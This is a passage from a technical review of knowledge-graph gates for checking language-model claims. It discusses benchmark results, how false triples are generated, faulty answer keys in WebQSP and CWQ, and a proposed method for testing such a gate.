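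The cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because the fully trained BERT had inputs just as long and still scored 92.7 percent. More training data evidently made up for the missing text. Few companies will have 86,000 labelled claims about their own graph, so the scores in the high seventies are a more realistic guide to how well a small trained checker would work for them. BERT scored lowest on multi-hop claims, at 80.1 percent, probably because triples within one step of the named entities don't always include the whole chain.

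### Adding the graph to a language model

For the last comparison, Upadhyay and colleagues took 300 test claims and put each one to two language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. One prompt asked for a verdict from memory. The other supplied the triples, told the model to use nothing else, and asked it to cite the triples it relied on. Both models improved:

| Model | From memory | With the triples | Gain in points |
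|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.67% | 84.33% | 12.67 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.67% | 84.00% | 9.33 |

Gains of this size on 300 claims are unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-4.1 mini, the graph corrected 49 wrong verdicts and made 21 right ones wrong. Both prompts failed on another 27 claims.

More than half of the gain came from existence claims, which made up less than a quarter of the sample. GPT-4o mini improved by 34 points on them and GPT-4.1 mini by 23. On the other 230 claims, the gains calculated from the paired results were about six and five points, respectively. The benchmark's convention matters most for existence claims. DBpedia lists no predecessor for Haring, for example, but a model answering from memory can't check that. The triples supply the information the benchmark uses to score the claim. The improvement is useful for a gate meant to enforce the graph, but it is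 weaker evidence that the graph makes a model more truthful. On multi-hop claims, GPT-4.1 mini got 73 percent right with or without the triples.

With the triples, GPT-4.1 mini correctly rejected 166 of the 177 refuted claims but accepted only 86 of the 123 supported ones. Its false acceptance rate was therefore about 6 percent and its false rejection rate 30 percent. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that it is easier to detect that something is absent than to confirm that it is present. In other words, the model tends to answer "refuted" when it overlooks the relevant triple among the dozens in its prompt.

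If these rates held in use and only 5 percent of claims were false, the gate would block about 47 false claims and 286 true ones of every 1,000 claims checked. Only 14 percent of its rejections would be correct, and its accuracy would drop from 84 to 71 percent.

Every reply cited at least one triple, and the average was about six. Upadhyay and colleagues take this to confirm that the model used the evidence, but they acknowledge that nobody checked whether the cited triples justify the verdicts. The prompt asked for citations, so their presence shows mainly that the model followed instructions.

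Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, and neither works through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models do. A current frontier model would probably do better with either prompt. The gain from the graph could shrink, because the model can already recall more of the facts, or grow, because it processes long lists of triples more reliably. KGHaluBench includes larger models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it tests their recall of facts, not how well they check claims against triples. A builder would need to repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use.

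### Where the false claims come from

Graphs mostly contain statements that their editors believe, so researchers who need false ones usually have to make them. The method affects how hard the test is. Starting from the example graph, these are the usual kinds:

| Kind of false triple | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Random swap | Lou Seal → mascot of → 2012 | A rule that mascots belong to teams |
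| Swap within a type | Lou Seal → mascot of → Los Angeles Dodgers | The stored triple and the one-team rule |
| Swap for the most similar entity | San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2013 | A complete list of wins |
| Real extraction error | San Francisco Giants → won World Series of → 2002, from a report that they played in it | Reading the source |

A checker can reject most random entity swaps by comparing entity types, without knowing any facts. Ma and colleagues avoided such easy cases by replacing an entity with another of the same type. Heo and colleagues went further and chose the replacement whose name was closest in meaning to the original, as measured by a language model.

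The risk with swapping is that the new triple may be true. If the graph lacks the 2014 win and a program changes "2012" to "2014", the test will label a true statement false and penalize every checker that gets it right. Ma and colleagues read through the altered triples and removed those that evidence still supported. Heo and colleagues' program removed only triples already in their set of true ones, so it couldn't catch a true fact missing from that set.

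Methods can rank differently on real errors than on artificial ones. On artificial errors in triples with rare relations, Heo and colleagues found that one web-style search followed by a verdict had a macro F1 of 0.777, against 0.656 for the model's memory. On the Korean company graph, where the errors were real, memory scored 0.483 and a single search 0.392. AgentKGV did best on both. The two tests also differ in other ways, but the reversal is still a good reason not to choose a method based on artificial errors alone.

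Ma and colleagues write that their balanced test sets are "not intended to reproduce the natural prevalence or full error distribution of deployed KGs". The share of false triples in a graph greatly affects how many of a checker's flags are correct. On the Wikidata set, where half of the triples were true, SHARP got 93.6 percent of triples right and accepted 89.1 percent of the true ones, so it must have rejected about 98 percent of the false ones. If it accepted true triples and rejected false ones at the same rates on a real graph where 5 percent of triples were false, about 32 percent of the triples it flagged would be false. If 1 percent of the graph's triples were false, about 8 percent of those flagged would be.

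### When the answer key is wrong

Several of the systems in earlier sections, including graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), got their main scores on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about Freebase. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected samples from 16 question sets by hand, including these two. They judged 52 percent of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.3 percent of 300 CWQ examples to be correct. They give the average across all 16 sets as 57 percent, although the rates in their table average closer to 56.

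Some of the listed answers are wrong or out of date. WebQSP lists 2005, a year, as the answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" and Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, an office he left in 2016. Other questions have many right answers but only one listed, or don't identify the person they are about, such as one asking what "George Wilson" does for a living. A few have no factual answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with children. The audit's rates seem to count poor questions along with wrong answers, so they don't mean that half of the listed answers are false. The samples are also small, and the WebQSP figure could be off by ten points either way.

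GCR could score 92.6 percent on a set with so many faults partly because it needed to produce only one of the listed answers. It also searched Freebase, the graph that the listed answers come from, with a model trained on questions of the same kind. A system can learn to reproduce an answer key, including its mistakes, and would then score higher than a more truthful system.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions about Wikidata. A language model writes each question along with a database query, and a program keeps the question only if the query returns the intended answer. In their own inspection, 96.3 percent of 300 samples were correct. The answers are still only as good as Wikidata, and the questions are deliberately hard. These are accuracy figures on the new set, first by exact wording and then with GPT-4o mini accepting answers that mean the same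 thing:

| System | Exact wording | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| GCR with GPT-4o | 49.4% | 59.0% |
| PoG, another graph system, with GPT-4o | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o given exactly the right triples | 82.5% | 84.9% |

The graph systems added four to six points. On WebQSP, GCR had added 33 points to ChatGPT's hit rate. The models and measures differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that WebQSP overstates how well systems built for it perform. Changing the scoring rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nine points, more than either graph system added. The last row shows that GPT-4o can usually use the right triples when given them. The graph systems mostly fail to find those triples, so the remaining gains would come from better retrieval.

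Labeling errors distort scores most when false claims are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false and that people mislabel 2 percent of the true claims and 2 percent of the false ones. They will mark 19 true claims as false and one false claim as true, so the test will have 68 claims labeled false, 19 of which are true. A perfect gate would pass those 19 and appear to miss 28 percent of the false claims. A test with realistic proportions therefore needs much more careful labeling than a balanced one.

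A checker that disagrees with a label isn't always clearly mistaken. SHARP rejected a triple that linked Dat Nguyen, a football player born in 1975, to an entity from the 1930s. The benchmark marks the triple as true, perhaps because the relation records only a loose affiliation. Ma and colleagues count this as SHARP's error and state that their accuracy figure measures agreement with the labels.

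### A test of the gate itself

None of the scores above isolates what a gate contributes. A builder could find out with the following test, which uses the same model throughout:

1. Collect the model's answers to real questions and save them. The false claims in them are then the model's natural mistakes, and they occur at their natural rate.
2. Have two people label each claim true, false or impossible to determine, without seeing the gate's verdict. They should use sources that the graph doesn't draw on. For a gate based on DBpedia, that rules out Wikipedia.
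3. Run the gate on the saved answers, and compare the result with releasing everything.
4. Repeat the run with altered copies of the graph, keeping a record of every change.

The comparison in step 3 shows what the whole gate does, but many gates include a language model that could catch some errors without any graph. A few extra runs can separate the two:

| Run on the same saved answers | What it measures |
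|---|---|
| No gate | The model's own error rate |
| Judge with no triples | What the judge catches from memory |
| Judge with triples about unrelated things | Whether the longer prompt alone changes its verdicts |
| Judge with the real triples | What the graph adds |

If the judge does as well with unrelated triples as with real ones, the graph isn't helping. Each run should also block or refer the same number of claims, because otherwise the strictest run will release the fewest errors regardless of what information it uses. As a baseline, the builder can block that number of claims at random.

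For step 4, the builder could remove 10, 20 and 40 percent of the triples that the true claims depend on. The builder could do this once at random and once by removing everything about certain entities, because gaps in real graphs cluster. In separate copies of the graph, the builder could corrupt 1, 5 and 10 percent of the triples by substituting outdated or closely related values. Zhou and colleagues' deletions and Sui and colleagues' alterations, described earlier, show how to do this, but both teams measured the quality of written answers, not a gate's decisions.

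The four designs should respond differently to missing and corrupted triples. Removing triples should raise a strict gate's false rejection rate almost in proportion. A contradiction check should block fewer claims, both true and false, because fewer triples remain to conflict with them. Corrupting triples should increase both error rates of a strict gate, but should affect a gate that consults a second source less. If a gate's verdicts hardly change even with the most heavily corrupted copy, its judge is probably relying on memory rather than the graph.

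The builder should also test the gate on the unaltered graph, because that graph's gaps and errors will be present when the gate is in use. Each wrong verdict should be traced to claim extraction, linking, search, the graph or the judge. Ma and colleagues did something similar for SHARP, and the largest group of errors on each of two test sets was one that a better judge wouldn't fix. On a Freebase set, 37 of 128 errors came from missing or overlooked evidence. On the matching Wikidata set, 14 of 63 came from identifying the wrong entity.

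Labelling is the main expense. If 5 percent of claims are false, 2,000 labelled claims will contain about 100 false ones. A gate that catches 90 of them has a true catch rate between 83 and 94 percent, which is precise enough for most decisions. With 300 claims, only about 15 would be false, and one extra catch would move the measured rate by almost seven points. The FactCheck benchmark's YAGO sample, with about 14 false triples, has the same problem. A builder who can't afford 2,000 labels could add known false claims to get a usable catch rate, as long as the false rejection rate is still measured on the model's ordinary output.
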